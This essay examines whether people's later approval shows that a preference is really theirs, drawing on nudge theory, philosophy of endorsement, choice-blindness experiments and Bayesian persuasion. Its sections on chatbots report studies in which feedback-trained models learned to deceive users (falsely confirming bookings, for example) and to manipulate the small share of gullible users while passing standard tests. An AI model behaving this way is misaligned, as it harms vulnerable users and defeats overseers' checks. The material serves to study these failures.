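The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the idea its best-known form in 2008, when they defended nudges. These are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any of their options. For example, an employer might enrol its staff in a pension plan but let anyone leave. Thaler and Sunstein wrote that the aim of such nudges is to make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves". Another economist, Robert Sugden, objected that this standard does not stop nudges from being paternalistic. Sunstein replies that he and Thaler accept that nudges are mildly paternalistic, and that they meant the standard to limit what paternalists may do. He compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which has better information about the route than the driver but lets the driver choose the destination.

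The standard works best when people already had a clear aim. Luke, one of Sunstein's invented characters, has heart disease and means to take his medicines but sometimes forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, which he is glad to get. Ted wants to give up smoking but fails until graphic pictures on the packets put him off. Both men would have welcomed the help in advance, so an observer could have confirmed that it served their aims before they approved of it. Jonathan likes making phone calls while he drives and has no wish to change, but he stops after seeing vivid warnings. He is now glad he stopped and can't imagine why anyone would take the risk. An observer who ignored every approval that followed an influence would have to ignore Jonathan's, although he seems only to have grasped a danger.

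Mary's case is harder. An automatic process enrols her in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers that plan and doesn't want to switch. In a parallel world the process enrols her in an expensive plan with generous cover, and she prefers that one. Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation. His doctor advises him to have it, stressing what he could lose by refusing, and he follows the advice. In his parallel world the doctor advises against it, stressing what he could lose by going ahead, and he follows that advice too. Sunstein concedes that the standard can't be used to choose between such worlds, though it still rules out some nudges, such as enrolling Mary in a plan she disliked. For the rest, he would investigate people's welfare directly or find out what informed people pick when they choose actively. He also admits that it is not entirely comforting if planners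 can meet the standard by altering people's preferences, and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

The difficulty is greater for bigger choices. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) apply the standard to transformative experiences, which change a person's life and can change what she values. They conclude that the standard gives no unique answer in these cases, because people might be happy with whichever choice they made. They think measures of welfare may settle the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared on one scale.

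A change of career may well be a choice of this kind. If the adviser steers the pharmacist towards teaching, she will probably be glad, but if it steers her towards running a hospital pharmacy, she may become glad of that instead. Suppose that 95 out of 100 people like her would approve in either case. Her approval then helps rule out lives that would make her miserable, but it doesn't help her brother decide which career she would have chosen for herself. An adviser whose owner sells courses for one of the careers can steer her towards it and keep her approval without coaching or lying.

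### How much does later gladness show?

People often make decisions by predicting what they will later approve of. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman describes choosing to work on a paper instead of seeing a film because she would be glad of it the next day, which looks like good reasoning. A fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason the same way, since she knows she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. Harman thinks the girl should still wait, and asks what is wrong with her reasoning.

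"Glad" in these arguments means preferring what happened, all things considered, rather than feeling happy about it. The arguments seem to rest on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be in no worse a position to know the facts or evaluate them. A parallel principle for beliefs is plausible, because we aim to believe what is true and the truth about a given question does not change. Harman argues that the principle for desires is false. Love can make it reasonable to prefer an outcome even though the alternative would have been better, and people love different things at different times. The young mother can admit that waiting would have been wiser and still reasonably prefer the world that contains her child. She does not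 have that reason before she conceives, because there is no child yet for her to love.

Harman asks whether a choice was right, not whether it was the person's own, but her example helps with both questions. The mother's love for her child is as much her own as any attitude could be, but it does not show that the decision to conceive was hers. An older boyfriend might have talked her into it, and she would love the child no less. Likewise, the pharmacist may become authentically attached to her pupils, but we cannot tell from that how she came to leave pharmacy.

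Harman still allows later gladness to count as evidence for a choice. In the case of the paper, she should work because things will go better if she does, and she will be glad for the same reason. Because gladness and good choices usually go together, gladness is good evidence for a choice unless something defeats it. Her partial list of defeaters includes unreasonable gladness, misleading evidence, love for someone, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. As in causal Goodhart, an influencer that produces gladness some other way breaks the connection between gladness and a good choice. It could do so benignly, by helping the pharmacist picture herself as a teacher until she can't identify with any other future.

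Asking people how strongly they approve would not solve this problem. Harman imagines a mother of four who has a happy career and family life but can barely make ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off. She will be glad of her decision either way, but more intensely if she has the child, because love stirs more passion than prudence does. An adviser rewarded for the strength of its users' approval would therefore have reason to favour choices that create attachments, whether or not those choices are wise.

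People who influence others tend to use the second-person version of the argument, "you'll be glad I did it." *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) examines it as a justification for deciding on someone else's behalf, mainly in the case of parents. Gerald Dworkin had described parental paternalism as a wager that children will later recognize its wisdom. Howard tests this with a story from the journalist A. J. Liebling, in which an old circus clown recalls that his father broke his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically, and blesses his father for it. The father may have predicted this gratitude correctly, but Howard thinks it obviously did not justify breaking his son's legs.

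One view is that an influencer who appeals to an endorsement he produced is arguing in a circle. John Rawls imagined a psychiatrist who considers giving a patient shock therapy that will replace one of her philosophical beliefs with another, which she will then sincerely accept. The psychiatrist can justify the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but he can explain why she will be glad only by citing the treatment. Rawls concluded that her later approval is irrelevant. Howard thinks this conclusion is too hasty, because every value has some cause. Piano lessons, for example, can help produce the taste that leads the grown child to approve of them. The patient may also develop new values over time and be able to defend them with reasons that do not mention the treatment.

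Howard proposes that predicted attitudes can help to justify a decision only if the person deciding considers all the relevant futures. This answers the case of the clown's father, because a boy with sound legs would hardly grow up wishing that someone had broken them. It helps less when the person would approve of whichever future came about, as in both of Mary's worlds. The proposal is also hard to apply in practice, because a company that collects ratings hears from each user in only one future.

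### Asking earlier, or asking for deeper approval

A simple repair would be to ask people before the influence as well as afterwards. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers someone who slightly prefers a life without children. The government nudges this person into adopting, and the new parent is delighted. If approval afterwards were enough, the nudge would be legitimate, which seems wrong. The person would have refused beforehand, so requiring approval at both times would correctly rule out the nudge.

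But Pettigrew shows that approval at both times is not enough. Suppose someone values the prospect of being a parent at 128 and remaining child-free at 120. After adopting, they would value being a parent at 12 and the child-free alternative at 8. They would approve of a nudge towards adoption both before and after it, and would mildly regret it if they stayed child-free. Yet the nudge takes them from a life they would value at 120 to one they value at 12. Harman left open whether someone who will be glad if she acts and sorry if she doesn't should therefore act. If the attitudes in Pettigrew's example are reasonable, it seems that she need not.

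An influencer can therefore pass both checks while doing harm. Suppose a companion app makes its user care less about everything, and leaves him caring slightly less about his friends than about the app. He wanted the app when he installed it and still prefers having it to going without. Comparing his preferences before and after doesn't reveal the harm, because the app has lowered the value he places on his life as a whole.

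Pettigrew's remedy is to combine the values that a person holds at different times, giving each a weight. If the present self gets three quarters of the weight and the future self one quarter, the unhappy parent's overall value for adopting is

$$\tfrac34\times128+\tfrac14\times12=99$$

which is below the 120 of staying child-free, so the nudge fails. The person who becomes a delighted parent starts by valuing parenthood at 8 and the child-free life at 12, and after adopting values parenthood at 128. The same weights give parenthood $\tfrac34\times8+\tfrac14\times128=38$ against 12. Pettigrew accepts that a government could then legitimately nudge this person to adopt, provided that the weighted values afterwards favour it too, as they would here.

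That result may be right for a well-meaning government, but the test is less safe if the influencer gains by passing it. With these weights, parenthood comes out ahead if the future self values it above 24, so an influencer that can produce enough enthusiasm afterwards can justify overriding a person's present preference. Pettigrew offers some protection by letting people give little weight to a future self whose values they find alien, and none to one whose values they find morally abhorrent. In this example, though, a future self who values parenthood at 128 needs only slightly more than a thirtieth of the weight for parenthood to come out ahead. Pettigrew also notes that many people have never settled how much weight to give their future selves. Someone who talks with an adviser every evening may settle it in those conversations. After seven months, it is also hard to say which of the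 pharmacist's answers came before the influence.

Frankfurt's theory suggests asking instead whether the pharmacist wants to have her wish to teach. This question can reveal a conflict, since people like Ted keep smoking while wishing they could stop. If a company kept its users by building up a craving, many of them might say they would rather not have it. The question is less useful when the influencer talks with people about what matters to them. The influencer may first shape the pharmacist's attitude toward wanting to teach, and the desire may then follow. Her two answers would then agree because both came from the same conversations.

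Another possibility is to ask a person about the influence on her choice rather than the result. Pettigrew points out that someone who wants to be the author of her own life, mistakes included, can be glad of a choice and still object that somebody nudged her into it. A questionnaire that covers only whether she is glad of the choice will miss that objection. Asking about the influence helps only if she knows what the adviser did. It also gives an adviser rewarded for her answer a reason to make her welcome its influence, which it could do by winning her trust, whether or not it deserves it.

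The most demanding version replaces a person's actual approval with the approval they would give under ideal conditions. Pettigrew reads Thaler and Sunstein's standard this way, with the person judging after the nudge and having all the relevant evidence, ample time and no irrational habits of thought. This test would detect that an adviser had lied about teachers' pay, but not that it had changed what the pharmacist values, because full information would leave her new values in place. In general, idealizing improves on a plain rating only to the extent that evidence, time and clear thinking would change the person's answer.

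Nobody can put a person into ideal conditions, so someone has to predict what she would endorse in them, and that prediction involves judgements of its own. Pettigrew gives the example of a nudge to pay £200 a month into a pension instead of £140. If someone refuses because she cares little about her old age, her idealized answer depends on whether that attitude counts as irrational, which economists and philosophers dispute. When the criterion is reflective endorsement, an influencer under pressure to meet it therefore has less reason to influence the person's answer and more reason to influence whoever makes the prediction. If the influencer makes the prediction, other people may not notice a mistake in it.

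### What a chatbot learns when approval is the reward

With simulated users, researchers can study approval as a training reward without harming anyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to avoid harmful behaviour. The model talked with users played by other language models, which responded with the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers then used a training method designed for such ratings to make approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and repeated the cycle with the altered model.

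The experiment covered four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist that they badly wanted to do something such as take drugs or steal, and approved if it supported them. In the second, users asked about politics and liked answers that agreed with them. In the third, users wanted to book tickets through a tool that returned an error they could not see. In the fourth, users were considering doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

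Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot learned to encourage the drug users and thieves and to agree with extreme political opinions. It told people that their bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of their trips. It didn't tell undecided users about the bad consequences of the harmful act, and this omission made them much more likely to go ahead. Their approval afterwards would satisfy a simple reading of "as judged by themselves". Williams and colleagues call the environment with undecided users unrealistic, because they designed it so that the harmful choice would feel good. It shows what training can do when people come to approve of a bad choice, but not how often people would come to approve of one.

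Most real users would probably not reward a therapist for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. The background descriptions of gameable users implied that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while other users appeared independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encouraged their harmful wishes, while it gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even in a version where the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

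A company that tracked average approval would be unlikely to notice that a small share of its users were being gamed. If 2% of users are gameable, winning over all of them can raise overall approval by at most two percentage points, which would look like a modest improvement. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations, each with a different user, would have a 13% chance of seeing no gameable users. Approval remains a reasonable sign of autonomy for most people but fails for those who most need protection from the influencer.

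Standard tests often missed the change too. Williams and colleagues ran two existing tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original, and when 2% of users were gameable, there was no difference in scores. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using another AI model to filter out problematic conversations reduced the harm in some settings and led to subtler manipulation in others.

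The researchers also had one of the trained models write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always defended its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, and it was quite often willing to deceive people for their supposed benefit. This resembles the reasoning of the clown's father. Written reasoning is weak evidence of intent because it may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. But it does suggest that anyone judging whether a person's approval counts should not be reassured by an influencer's stated concern for that person.

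The main limitation is that no real people took part. The models were also small by today's standards, with at most 27 billion parameters, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Training was unstable when conversations ran to as many as ten exchanges. A system that learned over months could plausibly do more to change what people want, but the experiment provides no evidence about that.

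A commercial product has since gone wrong in a similar way. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the company changed several things at once, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. Some expert testers had felt that the model behaved slightly oddly, but the users who tried it before release seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. Users' approval in a trial can therefore count in favour of releasing a model that its own developer soon judges harmful.

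### What people approve of in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest body of evidence from real users. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could distort someone's beliefs, lead them to make value judgements that aren't their own, or lead them to act against their values. For example, one user might ask whether his partner is abusive and accept Claude's verdict, and another might send a break-up message exactly as Claude wrote it.

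Severe cases were rare, at roughly 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The users were seldom passive. They asked for verdicts and scripts, and usually accepted what they got. This complicates the idea of an influencer working to obtain approval, since people often handed over their judgement willingly. On Sharma and colleagues' definition, deference disempowers someone only if it leads to false beliefs, or to judgements or actions that conflict with that person's values.

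Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, whether that potential concerned beliefs, value judgements or actions, and this held across subject areas. A company that rewarded a system for these ratings alone would risk encouraging such conversations.

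Some conversations also contained evidence that the distortion had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they appeared to have acted against their values or made judgements that weren't their own. The classifiers recognized distorted actions and judgements partly through expressions of regret, such as a user complaining that a message Claude had drafted "wasn't me", and people who express regret in a conversation can be expected to rate it badly. The low ratings therefore don't establish that people disapprove whenever an influence has led them away from their values. Someone who has taken on Claude's values and is content with them would leave no such sign, so the study doesn't show how that person would rate the conversation.

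The main sample of 1.5 million conversations contained evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no detected case in which a value judgement had actually become distorted. Sharma and colleagues warn that this does not prove that none occurred. They saw only single conversations, and a person may take years to realize that her values have drifted, or may never realize it. Any undetected cases matter most to the question of endorsement, because they would include people who sincerely approve of values that somebody else has given them.

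Users who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and users are more likely to rate a conversation that was unusually good or bad. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may give a positive rating because she liked the help with a letter, even though she disliked the verdict on her sister. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that left the judgement to them. The higher approval could come from the influence itself, or from something that tends to accompany it, such as warmth or a long conversation about a personal problem.

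Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Myra Cheng and colleagues that provides some of the missing comparison. Cheng's team had people discuss conflicts from their own lives with an AI model. Those who talked with a sycophantic version became less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers as better and were more willing to use it again. Since the researchers assigned the versions, the difference in approval can't be due to people who like flattery choosing the sycophantic one. The study shows that the same replies can raise approval and harden people's positions, but it does not settle whether the users' new conviction was inauthentic.

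Developers seldom train on raw ratings alone. They often reward answers that score highly on a preference model, which predicts people's evaluations. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to lead a model to take over the user's judgement, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to pick the best answer. Picking from more answers barely changed how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgement. The grader that counted such answers was noisy, so the true effect may be even smaller than measured.

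The preference model neither reproduced the clear tilt in the users' ratings nor corrected for it. That is better than the result of rewarding thumbs-up directly in the simulations, but it offers little protection. If a developer adds some other pressure towards taking over decisions, such as a reward for finishing tasks quickly, a preference model like this one would not counteract it. Picking the best of 32 answers is also mild optimization compared with full training, so the test can't show what happens under stronger optimization.

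### Reliance that a person would endorse

AI developers also use endorsement as a standard of conduct. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave and which it uses in training. The constitution accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. But if they have said that they want to improve their own skills, just giving them the code may not be in their interest.

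This standard is more demanding than a rating. A user may enjoy flattery that she would reject if she recognized it, and a model that follows the standard should not offer it even if it would earn a thumbs-up. The coding example is also an easy case, much like Luke's text messages, because the person knew what she wanted before the conversation started. The pharmacist's reliance on her adviser is harder to assess, because the phrase "on reflection" doesn't specify whether her present or earlier view should count. The conversations helped form the attitudes she would reflect with now. If the adviser instead tries to predict what she would have thought seven months ago, it has to decide why that view should count for more than her present one.

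Anthropic faces the same problem as anyone who works to obtain an endorsement, because it trains Claude on the constitution and hopes Claude will agree with it. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that this training shapes Claude's endorsement, so it does not treat the endorsement as strong evidence that it has got things right. It does want to hear where Claude disagrees.

Disagreement can still be useful evidence when agreement no longer is. Suppose that after training, Claude would object to 1% of the sound passages in such a document and 5% of the unsound ones. Its agreement with a passage is then almost no evidence that the passage is sound, since it would agree with 99% of the sound passages and 95% of the unsound ones. An objection, however, multiplies the odds that a passage is unsound by five. The same can hold for people. If an adviser has spent months earning the pharmacist's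 approval, her brother learns little from that approval, but he should take seriously any doubt she still expresses. Her doubts remain informative only while they are more common about preferences that aren't her own, and an adviser rewarded for removing doubts has a reason to remove the doubts about those preferences first.

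## Can a record of someone's reasoning show that they reached a preference themselves?

A deliberation trace seems to be better evidence than a bare yes because it gives an observer more to check. When the pharmacist says only that she is glad to want to teach, her brother can believe her or not. If she adds that she likes talking to patients and that the drop in pay is small, he can look up the pay scales and ask why a liking for patients should lead her to teach instead of work in a clinic. He can also check the order of events in the chat logs. If she was already calling herself a future teacher in March and first asked about pay in April, the pay probably didn't decide the matter.

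A record of a person's reasoning can mislead a reviewer in two ways, even if everyone is honest. The reasons the person gives may not be what produced their preference. Or those reasons may be good and may have produced it, but an adviser determined where they would lead by choosing what the person saw. Logs give limited help with the first problem because they record what the person read and wrote, but not which parts had an effect. For that, the reviewer depends on the person's own account.

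### Reasons that did not cause the choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic case against trusting people's accounts of their own reasoning. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied it.

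Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by applying a general theory about what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking inward at what did. In another study, 152 students read a harrowing passage from a novel, but some of their copies left out a description of a baby's filthy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted much the same, so an outsider could have guessed what the readers reported.

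On this account, people explain themselves accurately when the real cause is noticeable and is something people expect to matter. A trace is therefore most likely to leave out influences that seem trivial. If the adviser always listed teaching last, and the last option had an advantage as it did with the stockings, the pharmacist would still explain the preference by talking about patients and pay.

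People can also be unaware that their opinions have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell, who led people to write essays against their own opinions while believing that they had a free choice. The writers' opinions moved towards the views in their essays. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one, while a control group remembered accurately. With dated chat logs, an observer could compare what the pharmacist wrote in the first month with what she now remembers thinking.

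These studies don't show how often people are wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stocking study, argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might know that she chose one pair of stockings over another by comparing their sheen, but not know that the pair's position had biased the comparison. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help the pharmacist's brother, who wants to know about causes.

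More recent evidence suggests that people know more about how they make choices than earlier studies indicated. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, that differed in nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 would be a perfect match. About half the participants in the home studies had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations fell only slightly when these people were excluded. Observers who saw all of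 someone's choices, and were paid for accuracy, described the weights less well than the person who had made the choices. This suggests that participants were doing more than inferring the weights from their own behaviour.

Morris and colleagues also explain why some older studies found so little self-knowledge. The researchers who ran those studies assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes and adds the results, so people who correctly reported using a shortcut would have looked mistaken. In the new studies, only 40% of participants weighed and added all the attributes.

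So the pharmacist may be right that contact with people now matters more to her than pay. But in these experiments participants saw every attribute on the screen, and nobody was trying to change how much they cared about each one. If seven months of encouragement had doubled the weight she puts on contact with people, she could report the new weight accurately without knowing what had changed it.

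### Explaining a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues at Lund University in Sweden found a way to test individual explanations. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13% of these trials, and in no more than 26% when everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed was included. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

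People explained the swapped faces about as readily as the faces they had chosen. Independent raters found no difference in how emotional, specific or certain the two sets of explanations were. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, such as a woman's dark hair when they had picked the blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice. A judge with only the transcripts could seldom have told which explanations were for a real choice.

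People are easy to fool about faces because few have much at stake in them. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested moral opinions instead in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half rated general principles, and the rest rated current controversies, such as whether the state should monitor e-mail to fight terrorism. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements but left the ratings in place, so that someone who had opposed surveillance now appeared to support it. When participants read out and explained their answers, they accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one.

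Participants with more extreme ratings were more likely to object, but they still accepted almost a third of the reversals when their original rating was a 1 or a 9. At least once, 53% of participants argued unambiguously for the opposite of their original view. Raters who did not know what anyone had answered placed each argument on the same scale. Their placements correlated with the false rating at 0.71 for accepted reversals, and with the true rating at 0.59 for unaltered answers. By this measure, people's arguments for opinions they had never expressed fitted those opinions at least as well as their other arguments fitted their real opinions.

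Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) report in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* that false feedback can also change what people later think. In their first experiment, 140 people rated 12 political proposals on a tablet. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved across the midpoint of the scale. Half the participants only read the answers back, and half also explained them. Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers. A few minutes later, they rated the same proposals again on paper. On issues where they had accepted the alteration, 73% of their new answers were on the other side of the midpoint from their original ones. A week later, 41% still were. On issues where the answer was unaltered or they had corrected it, only 10% to 12% of answers crossed the midpoint at either time.

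The shift was larger among people who had given reasons. On a 100-point scale, accepted alterations moved later answers about 17 points more than corrected ones when people had only read the answers back, and about 26 points more when they had also explained them. A second experiment with 232 people reproduced the pattern. The two groups aren't fully comparable, because people who had to explain themselves also corrected somewhat more of the alterations in the first experiment (53% against 44%), and the ones they accepted may have concerned issues on which they were easier to move. Across all altered answers, corrected or not, explaining made no significant difference. With that reservation, the result suggests that asking for a record of someone's reasoning can affect the preference itself. An institution that makes people justify a preference before respecting it could be entrenching one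 that someone else gave them.

An AI adviser that remembers past conversations could easily cause the same effect without trickery. Suppose it begins a conversation in June by summarizing the one in March, and misreports the pharmacist's complaint about one bad week as a settled view that dispensing is pointless. If she doesn't correct the summary and goes on to explain why dispensing is pointless, the log will contain a false report of her opinion followed by real arguments for it in her own words.

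### Do people miss the swap or keep quiet about it?

In a typical choice-blindness experiment, nobody tells participants to report errors, so they may notice a swap without mentioning it. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) tested this with an eye tracker. In the first of two experiments, 41 people chose between photographs on a computer and later saw the wrong picture in 8 of 30 trials, for five seconds each time, before explaining their choice. They objected to 56% of the swaps. But when the researchers later revealed the manipulation and asked which trials it had affected, participants identified 84% of the swaps, with few false alarms. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened at swaps they hadn't objected to.

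The second experiment used black-and-white faces, which are closer to the original material, and the results were less clear. The 23 participants objected to 60% of the swaps, but afterwards identified only 43%, and they neither reported nor remembered about a quarter. Swaps were easier to detect in both experiments than in the card trick, because there were more of them and no sleight of hand to persuade people that the wrong picture must be theirs. The early studies probably overstated how much people miss, by an amount that depends on the set-up.

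The Lund group has responded to the objection that participants notice the swap but are too polite to say so. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 80 people chose between faces on a computer that always offered a button to say they preferred the other face. They still kept the wrong face in 77% of the trials in which the computer had simply swapped the two. Objecting took one click, so embarrassment in front of an experimenter is a less plausible explanation, though someone who noticed the swap and didn't mind would also have left the button alone. The paper also cites studies that found no link between choice blindness and a wish to make a good impression. *Choice blindness in autistic and non-autistic people* (2024) compared 21 non-autistic adults with 16 autistic adults, a group less susceptible to social demands, but samples that small could easily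 miss a moderate difference. The lasting shifts in political opinion are harder to explain as politeness, since someone only humouring the experimenter had little reason to keep it up on paper a week later.

Even if the critics are right, reasoning traces are hardly more useful as evidence. Ten people in the photograph experiment never objected to a swap, although they later identified almost seven of the eight swaps on average. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted that they had given reasons for choosing those pictures. A person can therefore give a fluent explanation for a choice they know they didn't make.

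Trust seems to affect how often people speak up. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues found in three experiments that participants reported more mismatches when the experimenter seemed less reliable (*Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, 2025). If the same holds outside the laboratory, people will correct a clumsy adviser more often than a polished one, so the polished adviser's logs will show less disagreement even if both make the same errors.

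### Good reasoning from chosen evidence

Suppose the pharmacist knows exactly why she wants to teach, and every step of her reasoning is sound. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far someone can steer even a perfect reasoner without saying anything false. In the paper's example, a prosecutor faces a judge who convicts only if the defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses what investigation to carry out and must report the result truthfully, whatever it is. The judge knows how the investigation works.

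Without an investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, the judge would convict only the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor gets more convictions from a test that, out of 100 defendants, flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, which is enough for the judge to convict, so all 60 go to prison.

In general, let $\mu$ be the share of guilty defendants and $q$ the share of innocent ones that the test flags. The judge convicts a flagged defendant if

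$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+(1-\mu)q}\ \ge\ \frac12$$

which holds as long as $q$ is no larger than $\mu/(1-\mu)$. With $\mu=0.3$ that limit is 3/7. At the limit, the share of convictions is $\mu+(1-\mu)q=2\mu$, so the prosecutor can convict twice as many people as are guilty. The judge has made no mistake, but has also gained nothing. Acquitting everyone would have been right in 70 cases out of 100. With the test, the judge is right about the 40 acquittals and 30 of the 60 convictions, which is again 70.

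The same arithmetic applies to a career. Suppose 30 out of 100 pharmacists like her would be suited to teaching, and each will retrain if she thinks she has at least a 50% chance of being suited. A company that sells the training offers each of them a trial day in a school, and picks a class so well behaved that all 30 who are suited to teaching enjoy the day, as do 30 of the 70 who are not. The 60 who enjoy it each have a 50% chance of being suited, so they retrain. Any of them could show a faultless reasoning trace in which she tried the work, allowed for the way an easy class flatters people, and drew the right conclusion. Nobody could tell from that trace that the company had designed the day to get as many customers as possible.

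A second opinion helps less if the company plans for it. Suppose each pharmacist also spends an afternoon with a retired teacher, who encourages everyone who is suited and half of those who are not, and retrains only if both experiences are encouraging. If the company had not planned for this, only 15 unsuited people would be encouraged by both, and the total who retrain would fall from 60 to 45. But the company could choose an even easier class, which 6/7 of the unsuited people enjoy. Then 60 unsuited people would enjoy the class and the retired teacher would encourage 30 of them, which, with the 30 suited people, would bring the total back to 60. A more discerning adviser would limit how far the company could raise the total. If the retired teacher wrongly encouraged only one unsuited person in five, at most 44 people would retrain, however easy the class.

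Some of the model's assumptions favor the influenced person, who knows how the company chose the class, as few real customers would. Others favor the influencer, who knows exactly how people will react. The model also doesn't show whether the influenced person has lost any autonomy. Friends and teachers choose evidence for people all the time, and on a strict coherentist view she only has to endorse the result to count as autonomous. Christman's historical test would take the process into account, but she was free to reflect throughout, so even that test may not settle the case.

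### Persuasion by sheer quantity of reasons

The prosecutor persuades by supplying truthful information, and in practice AI systems also seem to change people's minds by supplying information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. The researchers chose the position each model would argue for in advance, from a politically balanced set. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

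The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. This moved opinion by an average of 10.6 points relative to a control group, compared with 8.3 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the person's moral values did worse than that plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion on average, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences between the experiment's conditions. A month after one set of conversations, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

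One part of the experiment resembles the training pressures described in earlier sections. The researchers built a model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion, and at every turn had it pick the one with the largest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. With openly available models, this raised the effect on opinions by 2.3 points. It also added about one checkable claim per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by about two percentage points. Selecting for changed opinions favored replies with more reasons, even though nobody had asked the system to give more.

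Claims were less accurate under the instruction to use facts. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% otherwise. But the false claims don't seem to be why people were persuaded. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Checking the facts in a person's trace would therefore catch some bad reasons, but would do little to distinguish people whose view an AI system had changed from people who had worked it out alone.

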